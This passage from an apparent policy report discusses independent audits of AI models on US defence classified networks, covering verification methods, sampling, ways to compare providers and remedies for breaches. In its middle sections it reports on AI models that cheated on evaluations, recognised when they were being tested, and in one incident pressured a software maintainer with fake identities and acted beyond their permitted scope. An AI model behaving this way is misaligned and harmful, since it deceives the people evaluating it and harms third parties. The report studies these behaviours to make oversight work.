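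A simple safeguard is to agree on the form of the result before the audit starts. The Department could promise to release a result of "met", "breached" or "undetermined" for each clause. If it released results for only five of six clauses, readers would know that it had withheld one.

Even an honest review may be slow. A Pentagon memo in October attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The contract should therefore set a deadline for the review, and the auditor should tell the congressional committees if the review misses it.

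### Attestation and commitments

In hardware attestation, a chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a record of the software it loaded. The auditor checks the signature with the chip maker's key. This could show that the approved model was running, even if the auditor doesn't trust the machine's administrator.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the method as "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two or three years of integration. None of the four large providers Ansari examined offered it in its AI service, which he attributes to their product decisions. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues instead that memory limits and slower performance make it impractical to run large models entirely inside protected hardware. Either way, an audit in 2027 shouldn't depend on the method.

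Attestation would also be weaker evidence when the party being checked controls the building. SecurityWeek reports that in an attack called TEE.fail, researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that attestation relies on. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the Department or its cloud operator has. Attestation is therefore better at catching a contractor's mistake than at proving that the Department didn't cheat.

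Protected hardware could make the test results more credible. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a test inside such hardware, which would sign a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. An outsider who was not allowed to see the model or the questions could then check that the result came from that model and those questions.

A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it, as the daily hash does for the log. Ordinary hashes are mature and take little compute, so an auditor could use them now. Researchers are extending the idea to the calculations inside a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that let a provider commit to all the intermediate values from one run of a small model in 5.8 milliseconds. A full proof for the same model took 388 seconds with an earlier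 system. The faster method checks only part of the calculation and reveals some of the weights, which may be acceptable when a cleared auditor is the only reader.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let an outsider confirm that a particular model produced a particular reply without seeing the model's weights. These proofs have improved quickly, but *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) from a model with 13 billion parameters. In September 2026, Ansari rated the method as still needing research, roughly five to ten years of it on his scale, and thought the overhead was far too high for commercial use.

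On 2 November Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype built with outside researchers. Its test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 chip processed about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Proving a request took about 72 times as much chip time as running it, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

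At that speed, one chip would take just over three days to generate proofs for 30,000 sampled requests of 1,024 tokens each. Computing time by itself would therefore not prevent an auditor from using FlashProve on a sample of short requests.

FlashProve's other limits matter more. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so it could not cover an agent reading a long intelligence file. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that a reply produced in the usual way could differ from what the proof covers. By default, each proof checks only one token, according to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*. Anthropic does not guarantee that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match.

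Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies and handles up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and the large sample has 30,000. Solberg intends Sable for open-weight models, so it might eventually suit the NVIDIA models that anyone can download.

Both systems require the provider to serve the whole-number version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random parts of the calculation as the provider ran it. At the default settings, a provider could substitute almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings require more resources.

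A cleared auditor may not need any of these proofs. Song points out that rerunning a request works well when the checker has the weights, the full context and the random seed that determined the model's choices. An ordinary customer never has all three, but an auditor inside the network could if the logs included the seed.

Even a perfect proof would show only which program ran. It could establish that the approved model traced six phones on 4 March, and perhaps that the approved classifier scored the request first, but not whose phones they were, why the analyst wanted them traced or whether a lawyer had approved the search. The customer here is also a state, and Ansari found no method that was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

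### Outsiders who already check defence work

The Department already relies on private assessors. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), many contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information need a certificate showing that they meet 110 security requirements. The contractor chooses and pays an accredited private firm, which visits to do the assessment. Government assessors handle the highest CMMC level. Private assessors undergo background checks, but these don't give them security clearances.

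CMMC shows that the Department will act on an outside firm's judgement. But CMMC assessors examine suppliers, not the Department, and the programme isn't evidence that the Department would let an outside firm read secret files.

Cloud authorisation comes closer to classified work, because the Defense Information Systems Agency must authorise a commercial cloud service before the Department can use it for secret information at IL6. An assessor must first examine the service's security controls, and private firms with cleared staff advertise such assessments. These assessments cover how well the cloud protects information, but not what analysts ask a model.

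Companies also operate the most restricted systems themselves. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) adds Oracle to the seven suppliers on Military Times' list. Oracle says its government cloud supports IL6, Top Secret and special access environments.

The closest precedent is financial auditing. Private accounting firms, overseen by the Inspector General, audit accounts across the Department, including those of intelligence agencies such as the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. These audits examine the Department's own conduct. The Inspector General's office audits the Department's accounts as a whole, and has repeatedly reported that it couldn't get enough evidence to give an opinion on them. An invoice for a satellite reveals less than an analyst's search for an informant, so this precedent doesn't settle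 how much an AI auditor should see. But together with the cloud assessments, it shows that outsiders can sometimes be given access.

### The risk of a leak

The security objection is still serious. An analyst who works on China sees searches about China, but an auditor who samples requests across the Department might see which officials the Department is watching in several countries, which phones it can trace and what it doesn't know. Someone could identify a source from a few of those searches, and if that source is an informant, a leak could get them killed.

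Clearances don't remove the risk of leaks. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took a vast number of National Security Agency documents as a contractor in 2013. So did Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who shared classified documents in an online chat group about a decade later. An audit could also make analysts hesitate over a lawful and urgent search because an outsider might question it afterwards.

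The best response is to limit what the auditors read. They can compare hashes, count log entries and check the dates of legal approvals without reading any prompts. Under the risk-based plan, they would read 3,750 of the 1,000,000 requests. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the auditee's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The Department could also assign different reviewers to different compartments, so that no reviewer saw everything.

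The network should log every file an auditor opens, as it should for any other user. Those logs should go to the Inspector General, not to the office under audit.

For a few programmes, even this may be too great a risk. The Inspector General or cleared staff from the congressional intelligence committees could examine those instead, and the independent auditor would state in the report that it didn't cover them. The committees should also learn how many requests the Department had excluded, because an office could avoid the audit by moving its work into an excluded programme. If the excluded share of requests rose from 2 per cent one year to 15 per cent the next, the committees would have reason to ask what work had been moved.

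## Comparing providers on the same measures

The Department has at least eight suppliers for its classified networks, and a member of Congress might reasonably ask which company's system best keeps to the limits. Audits of separately negotiated agreements can't show that, because each audit measures a company against the terms of its own agreement.

Suppose one analyst uses an OpenAI model to track a single American, and another does the same with a Google model. The first use breaks OpenAI's published surveillance clause, which covers any deliberate surveillance of Americans. The second may not break Google's reported clause, which concerns mass surveillance. If it doesn't, auditors would record a breach only for OpenAI, and the company with the stricter limit would look worse.

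Other differences can mislead in the same way. The number of flags depends on each classifier's threshold. A provider that writes its own test questions may write easy ones. A report on a quiet quarter will probably contain fewer incidents than a report on the first three months of a war.

### What has to be the same

To compare two providers, an auditor has to hold seven things constant:

- **The claim.** Both tests concern the same act, such as tracing a named American with purchased data, whatever each contract says about it.
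- **The test items.** Both systems receive the same requests with the same supporting files.
- **The model version.** The auditor tests the version each provider supplied to the Department, on the same date or over the same period.
- **The safeguards.** Classifiers are on for both systems or off for both.
- **The harness.** This is the software and settings through which a tester runs a model, including its memory, its tools and any cap on computing power.
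- **The scoring rule.** The auditor decides beforehand what counts as a refusal.
- **The number of trials.** Each system gets the same number of requests and the same number of attempts at each.

Systems are worth testing with their classifiers both on and off, because the provider might later loosen the classifiers. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. If a system refuses 96 of 100 prohibited requests with its classifiers on and 60 with them off, more than a third of its refusals depend on the classifiers.

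Five measures would cover most of what an outsider needs to know.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with prohibited requests | Prohibited test requests the system carries out, as a share of all prohibited test requests | Answers that help only partly |
| Wrong refusals | Permitted test requests the system refuses, as a share of all permitted test requests | Users who have stopped asking |
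| Detection | Prohibited test requests the monitor flags, as a share of all prohibited test requests | Flags that nobody reviews |
| Time to report | Time from the start of an incident to the first report to an outside body | Incidents nobody discovers |
| Log coverage | Requests with a complete log entry, as a share of the cloud operator's own count | Requests that bypass both counts |

The first two measures have to be reported together. Suppose one system refuses 96 of 100 prohibited requests and 30 of 100 permitted ones, while another refuses 92 and 5. The first system has the better compliance rate, but it would refuse almost one in three requests from an analyst doing lawful work. Detection needs its own measure because a system can answer a request and still flag it for review.

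The first three measures describe the provider's system. Reporting times and log coverage also depend on the Department, so a poor result on either doesn't show whether the provider or the Department was at fault.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions. In September ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, with two harnesses. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

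The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's maker designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The two best scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

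Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools, and it plans to publish both with labels. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

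OpenAI had already objected to Sol's low scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has likewise found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability.

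An auditor comparing Pentagon suppliers' models should test each model twice, once in a common harness and once in the Department's own software. The common harness is needed because if each model ran in different software, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model or the software had caused a difference. A supplier could fairly argue for testing in the software analysts use, and that test would show what analysts actually get.

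### How to count a doubtful answer

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks that the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

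| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. After discarding the attempts, METR had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and it considered none of the three estimates robust.

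The scoring rule also affected how Sol compared with Anthropic's models. Under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If METR had counted cheating as success, Sol would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Some responses in a refusal test are also hard to classify. Suppose a model receives 100 prohibited requests. It refuses 88, answers 4 in full, and in the other 8 declines to trace the person but explains how the analyst could do it. Its refusal rate is 96 per cent if those eight count as refusals and 88 per cent if they don't. An auditor who decided how to count them after seeing the results could move a provider up or down the ranking.

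### When a gap is too small to rank

Suppose two providers take the same test of 100 prohibited requests. Provider A's system refuses 96 and Provider B's refuses 92. A different set of 100 requests might have produced a different gap, so the auditor needs to know how far the result could vary by chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 100 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 100) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points.

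The 95 per cent interval for the 4-point gap extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about −2.6 to 10.6 points. It includes zero and negative values, so B's system might be as good as A's or better, and the auditor shouldn't rank them.

With 1,000 requests each and the same refusal rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.9 to 6.1 points. The auditor could then say that A's system probably refuses more requests of this kind. About 270 requests each would be just enough for the interval to exclude zero.

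This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Because both systems received the same requests, the auditor can also look only at the requests on which they differed. The evidence for A is strongest if it refused everything B refused and four more. If the systems were equally good, each of those four differences would be equally likely to favour either provider, and all four would favour the same provider one time in eight, so this is still weak evidence for a ranking.

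Sending each of the 100 requests ten times would produce 1,000 answers and show how consistently each system handled those requests, but the auditor would know no more about how each system handles other requests.

### What the British tests can rank

AISI has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent searches a simulated environment for a hidden code. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how often the models tried a shortcut that broke the rules or went beyond the task's scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview.

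Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for every model. If that is right, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is 6.3 points, with an interval of about 2.4 to 10.3, so GPT-5.4 probably cheated more often on these tasks. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 is 3.6 points, with an interval of about −0.4 to 7.5, so it is unclear which of them cheated more often.

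The real intervals may be wider. AISI's suite has 95 narrow cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so each model's 475 runs may be five attempts at every task. Those runs would contain less information than runs on 475 separate tasks.

AISI also warns that the rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. If it missed more cheating by one company's models than by the other's, the ranking could change. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had less evidence about those two.

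AISI's ability results also don't clearly rank the top models. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent. At those rates, each model would need about 2,000 independent attempts for the confidence interval around the 2.8-point gap to exclude zero. GPT-5.5 also completed a long simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 per cent.

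A test that went wrong in July produced a more alarming comparison. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

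Those totals overstate the difference, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Such actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for Sol. Mythos 5 still looks worse, but the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that it wrongly appeared to require going beyond the permitted scope.

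The incident can't be used to compare the products as sold, because AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access. OpenAI notes that the agents received no explicit instructions on how they could use that access. The incident is good evidence that such behaviour is possible, but it doesn't show which company's system would be safer on a classified network with its safeguards running.

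Response time also needs to be measured from a fixed starting point. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. For the same events, one organisation could report a response time of one hour and another could report three days.

### Indices and public benchmarks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for nine AI companies. In the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI received an F. Seven experts graded the companies using evidence on 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

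OpenAI's overall score was 2.28 and Google DeepMind's was 2.01, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether that gap is larger than the reviewers' disagreements.

The July edition added an indicator for military use, which covers a company's defence work and the policies, transparency and safeguards that govern it. The index now covers the Pentagon's agreements, but only through public statements, contracts and press reports, some of them disputed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies claim.

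Reviewers also didn't grade military work separately. They gave one grade for all nine indicators of current harm, which also include privacy and the watermarking of AI output. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, although the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Reflection also supply the classified networks but have no grade in the index.

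A different project, led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to new indicators, because the 2025 edition was the first to change the original ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Scores from the same year are easier to compare. In 2025, the 13 companies formed three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points (Stanford University, 2025).

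The new indicators cover usage data and monitoring, which could encourage companies to publish figures an auditor needs. However, the index measures what each company discloses about its flagship models. A provider could earn points for clearly describing a monitor that misses most misuse, and its score wouldn't show how a version built for the Department behaves.

The industry consortium MLCommons comes closer to a common test of refusals. Its AILuminate benchmark gives chatbots hazardous prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades them by how often they give unsafe answers. The Department would need a different set of prompts, because a chatbot can judge these without secret context but would need it to judge a request to trace a phone.

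Government bodies have the expertise to build such a comparison. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. An international network of such bodies also met in Seoul to work on common testing practice. But these tests mainly measure what a model can do. None of the cross-company comparisons by AISI, MLCommons, Stanford or the Future of Life Institute measures whether the versions on the Department's classified networks stay within their usage limits.

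### Gaming and test recognition

A provider that expects its score to affect its next contract has a reason to improve the score without improving the system. The easiest way to raise a refusal rate is to refuse every request that mentions a person, although the rate of wrong refusals would expose this. A provider could also train its model on the test questions, or shorten its reporting times by classifying fewer events as incidents.

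Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but define their own metrics, and to protect their criteria against gaming. In a comparison of several providers, one body should keep the questions secret and replace most of them each year. It should repeat the rest, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a score changed because of the system or the test. For example, if 50 of 250 questions are repeated and a provider's refusal rate on those rises from 80 to 98 per cent but is only 80 per cent on the new ones, the repeated questions have probably leaked.

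Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if a model can tell that a new question is part of a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, and cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

If models can recognise tests, this could distort a ranking of providers as well as inflate every score. Suppose provider A's model recognises 60 per cent of the test requests and behaves better when it does, while provider B's recognises 10 per cent. A might then have a higher refusal rate only because its model is better at spotting tests. METR says it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they could have learned to evade detection.

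Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently report cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

The auditor could instead make the test more like real work. Genuine prohibited requests are rare, but the auditor could take permitted requests from the logs and change one fact in each so that it becomes prohibited. For example, the auditor could replace the foreign owner of a phone with an invented American and leave the files and the analyst's wording unchanged. If a system refuses 96 per cent of the specially written requests but 70 per cent of these altered ones, the auditor should trust the lower figure more. A model might still detect the change, so this method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

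### Different missions

The objection that missions differ too much for one scale is partly right. A model that drafts supply orders rarely gets a request to track someone, while an intelligence analyst's model handles personal data all day. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they work with classified material. Fewer refusals may be what an analyst needs, and they should count against the model only when the requests are prohibited.

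An average across missions can reverse the ranking of two providers. If the auditor draws test requests in proportion to how the Department uses each system, and A's system mostly does intelligence work while B's mostly does office work, the two averages will reflect different mixes of work.

| | Refusal rate, office work | Refusal rate, intelligence work | Share of test from intelligence work | Overall refusal rate |
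|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 99% | 90% | 90% | 90.9% |
| Provider B | 98% | 88% | 10% | 97.0% |

A's system refuses a higher share of prohibited requests in both kinds of work, but its overall refusal rate is six points lower because it does more of the harder kind. The auditor should therefore publish a result for each mission and compare providers only where they do similar work.

Some useful comparisons would still be possible. Maven's users have already compared ChatGPT with Grok, so the Department evidently considers some work similar enough to compare suppliers on. The next such trial could include prohibited requests as well as ordinary ones.

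## Reporting the findings and acting on them

After auditing a classified deployment, an auditor can tell the public whether they found a breach of a particular clause, how thoroughly they looked and what they couldn't examine, but not whom an analyst searched for or what the analyst found. Congress and the provider need more detail, so the auditor has to write more than one report.

### Three versions of the report

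Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It would also list anything the auditor left out and explain why, for example because the auditor was refused access. The company's board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair.

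An audit of a Pentagon agreement examines two organisations, and most of the provider's executives have no clearance. It would need three versions:

- **The full report** contains the suspicious requests, the tasking orders and the auditor's reasoning on each undecided case. It goes to the Department, the Inspector General and the armed services and intelligence committees.
- **The provider's version** covers what the company may need to fix, such as a classifier that missed a request. It leaves out targets and orders. Cleared staff read it, and executives get an unclassified page.
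- **The public statement** gives the scope, period, assurance level, exclusions, result and expiry conditions.

Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft and keep its objections on record. The Department and the provider should both have that chance. The committees should then receive the full report on the same day as the Department, so that nobody can delay it.

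The auditor should write the public statement, because both organisations have an interest in its wording. The lead auditor should also sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that this improves results.

### A specimen public statement

This invented statement concerns a clause like OpenAI's March amendment:

> This audit covered the ban on intentional domestic surveillance in the Department's agreement with Provider A, on one classified network, from 1 January to 30 June 2027. It was published in December 2027, with an assurance level of AAL-2 for both the provider and the Department. The cloud operator counted 6,000,000 requests, and the auditors read a random sample of 30,000. The audit excluded restricted programmes, which made 2 per cent of the requests, and another 0.4 per cent that had no complete log entry. The auditors found a breach because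 three requests in the sample broke the clause. They could not decide eleven others because the clause does not define "intentionally". This statement stops being a guide to current use on 30 June 2028, or earlier if the provider changes the model or its safeguards, the Department connects new data about people, or the parties amend the clause.

Three breaches in a sample of 30,000 requests is one in 10,000, which would mean about 590 breaches among the 5.86 million requests the sample represents. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 120 to 1,700, assuming the auditors recognised every breach they read. The statement should include that estimate, because readers might otherwise conclude that there were only three breaches.

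| Inference | Does the statement support it? |
|---|---|
| Someone broke the clause | Yes |
| The Department broke the law | No, because the clause may forbid more than the law does |
| The provider's classifier failed | No, because it may have flagged all three requests |
| The restricted programmes complied | No, because the auditors did not examine them |
| Analysts did not run similar searches on another company's model | No, because the audit covered one provider |
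| Breaches were still happening in December | Only weakly, because the evidence ends in June |

One proven breach is enough for a result of "breached", however many logs are missing. If the auditors had found no breaches, the missing logs would have made the result "undetermined".

The finding about January to June remains true after the statement expires, but it is no longer a guide to later use. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to name the model version, safety settings and deployment route it depends on, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. On a classified network, the change itself may be secret, so the auditor could announce that the statement had lapsed without giving the reason.

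### Disputes over redactions

The Department's classification officials would decide what must stay secret, and the provider could ask the auditor to remove trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. This could work for trade secrets, but a private arbitrator has no power to declassify government information.

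The executive order on classification also allows people with authorised access to a secret to challenge its classification and appeal to a panel drawn from several departments and agencies. A cleared auditor could probably use this process, but it can be slow and the panel is part of the executive branch. The contract should therefore provide for a faster review by the same cleared outsider, such as a retired judge, who rules on refusals of access.

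Suppose the Department wants to delete the word "breached" because a foreign government might infer that the network holds phone records. The auditor could reply that the statement does not mention phones. The reviewer would have ten working days to recommend one version.

If the Department rejected the recommendation, the public statement would say that the Department had withheld the result against the reviewer's advice, and the committees would still see the result. The parties would have to agree to include that sentence before the audit, because the Department would have a strong reason to refuse afterwards.

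### What the contract allows after a breach

Once the auditor reports a breach, the provider may have a claim against the Department. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally couldn't sue to protect other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat an unlawful search as a breach of its own agreement. So a clause that only repeats the law can still give the company a remedy.

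That remedy may be worth little. Under a standard procurement contract, the provider keeps working and files a claim later, and Tillipman notes that the relief is usually money. An improper search may cost the provider nothing, so it is hard to say what the Department would owe. Paying the company wouldn't help the person whose records the analyst searched.

The Contract Disputes Act, which governs those claims, doesn't cover Other Transaction agreements. The parties to such an agreement could therefore require a prohibited use to stop within three days, or they could accept terms that leave the provider with no useful remedy.

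OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms, but it hasn't published the provisions on notice, disputes or "cure" (a chance to correct a breach before the other side can leave). The Department could cure a missing log by repairing the logging system, but it can't cure a search that has already happened. It might still argue that deleting the results was enough.

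Courts are unlikely to act quickly. Anthropic filed its D.C. Circuit case on 9 March 2026 and asked for an emergency order two days later. The court refused on 8 April, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. It expedited the case but did not rule until 25 September, 200 days after the filing. The case was about excluding a supplier, but a court would probably be similarly reluctant to grant a provider an urgent order over a usage limit in wartime.

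Termination would stop future use of the model. But by December, the results of a search made in March could be in an intelligence report and two other databases. The contract should require the Department to trace and remove those copies, and to keep one under seal for investigators.

### When the customer depends on the system

A customer that relies on a model may resist losing it, and the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when the Department's leaders realised how dependent they were on one software provider, with no alternative. Defense One (2026) reported that replacing Claude would mean reconfiguring the data operators fed into models and checking that each replacement worked as the military expected.

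In early March the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The affected systems included some for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, CBS News reported. But her memo let offices keep using the products after the deadline for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

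Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff resisted the order and delayed the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. Others went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

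Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes the technical side as much easier, since swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The two accounts can both be true, because installing a new model doesn't rebuild or certify the software around it.

The Department missed its end-of-August deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson as saying in October that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that sources told the BBC the Department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering a week before its announcement.

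Many of these sources are anonymous, and some liked Claude and may have exaggerated how hard it was to replace. The missed deadline is stronger evidence. The removal took about seven months even though the Department's leaders wanted it, so a provider that terminated its agreement against their wishes could expect more resistance. When Trump ordered the phase-out, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Amodei had already offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

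The Department now has at least eight suppliers for its classified networks, so losing one should be less disruptive. But a supplier's threat to terminate its contract is also weaker, because the Department could move the prohibited work to a company with looser limits.

### Remedies that could act sooner

Four other remedies could take effect before a contract claim or termination.

| Remedy | Who can trigger it | What it needs |
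|---|---|---|
| Suspending one use | The auditor, by reporting a breach | A clause that defines the use and the deadline for stopping it |
| Notice to the Inspector General or a committee | The auditor, the provider or Department staff | No new law for a voluntary report, but a clause or statute to make reporting a duty |
| Payment tied to a current audit | The contracting officer or Congress | A payment clause for the provider, a condition on funds for the Department |
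| Protected disclosure | An employee of the Department or a contractor | Whistleblower law that covers the breach |

The provider shouldn't be the only party able to trigger a remedy. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit held that the Department could exclude a supplier for refusing contract terms. In October, seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. They were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, but a provider deciding whether to report a breach would have to consider the same risk.

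**Suspension** is the most direct remedy. If the three requests in the specimen used purchased location data, the Department could disconnect that data from the model and leave everything else running. An analyst could still search the data with other software, so the auditor should check for that too.

**Notice** doesn't stop a prohibited use, but it gets the evidence to people who can, and existing law already gives it some force. When an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem to an agency head, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days. The Secretary can still block some investigations, so the auditor should also notify the committees directly.

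**Withholding payment** whenever an audit lapses gives the provider a reason to cooperate, but it also lets the Department save money at the provider's expense by obstructing the audit of its own conduct. The contract should therefore require the Department to keep paying a provider that has cooperated, and Congress should withhold funds from the office that hasn't. Congress used that method in the fiscal 2026 defence law, which held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Department supplied unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats.

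**Protected disclosure** could expose a breach before the next audit. Federal law (10 U.S.C. § 4701) forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or other listed recipients. These include violations of law related to a contract and abuses of authority. An employee who reported a use that broke the contract but no law might not be protected. The statute refers to contracts and grants, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers Other Transaction agreements. It also has exceptions for intelligence work.

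Congress could close these gaps by explicitly protecting employees who report breaches of AI usage limits. Employees would still have to use cleared channels. An employee who sees only part of a search may misunderstand it, so a report should start an inquiry but not trigger a suspension by itself.

### Stopping a use without stopping an operation

The government's most serious objection is that a remedy could disable a system during an operation. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might try to do this "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, but the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

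A remedy can respect that concern by giving neither the auditor nor the provider the power to shut off the model. The auditor would report the breach, and Department staff would stop the prohibited use within, say, 72 hours, while the model kept running for everything else.

Even a narrow suspension could do harm if, for example, soldiers were using the same location data to find hostile phones near a base overseas. In that case, the Department could instead require a lawyer's approval for each search likely to return Americans' data and let the other searches continue.

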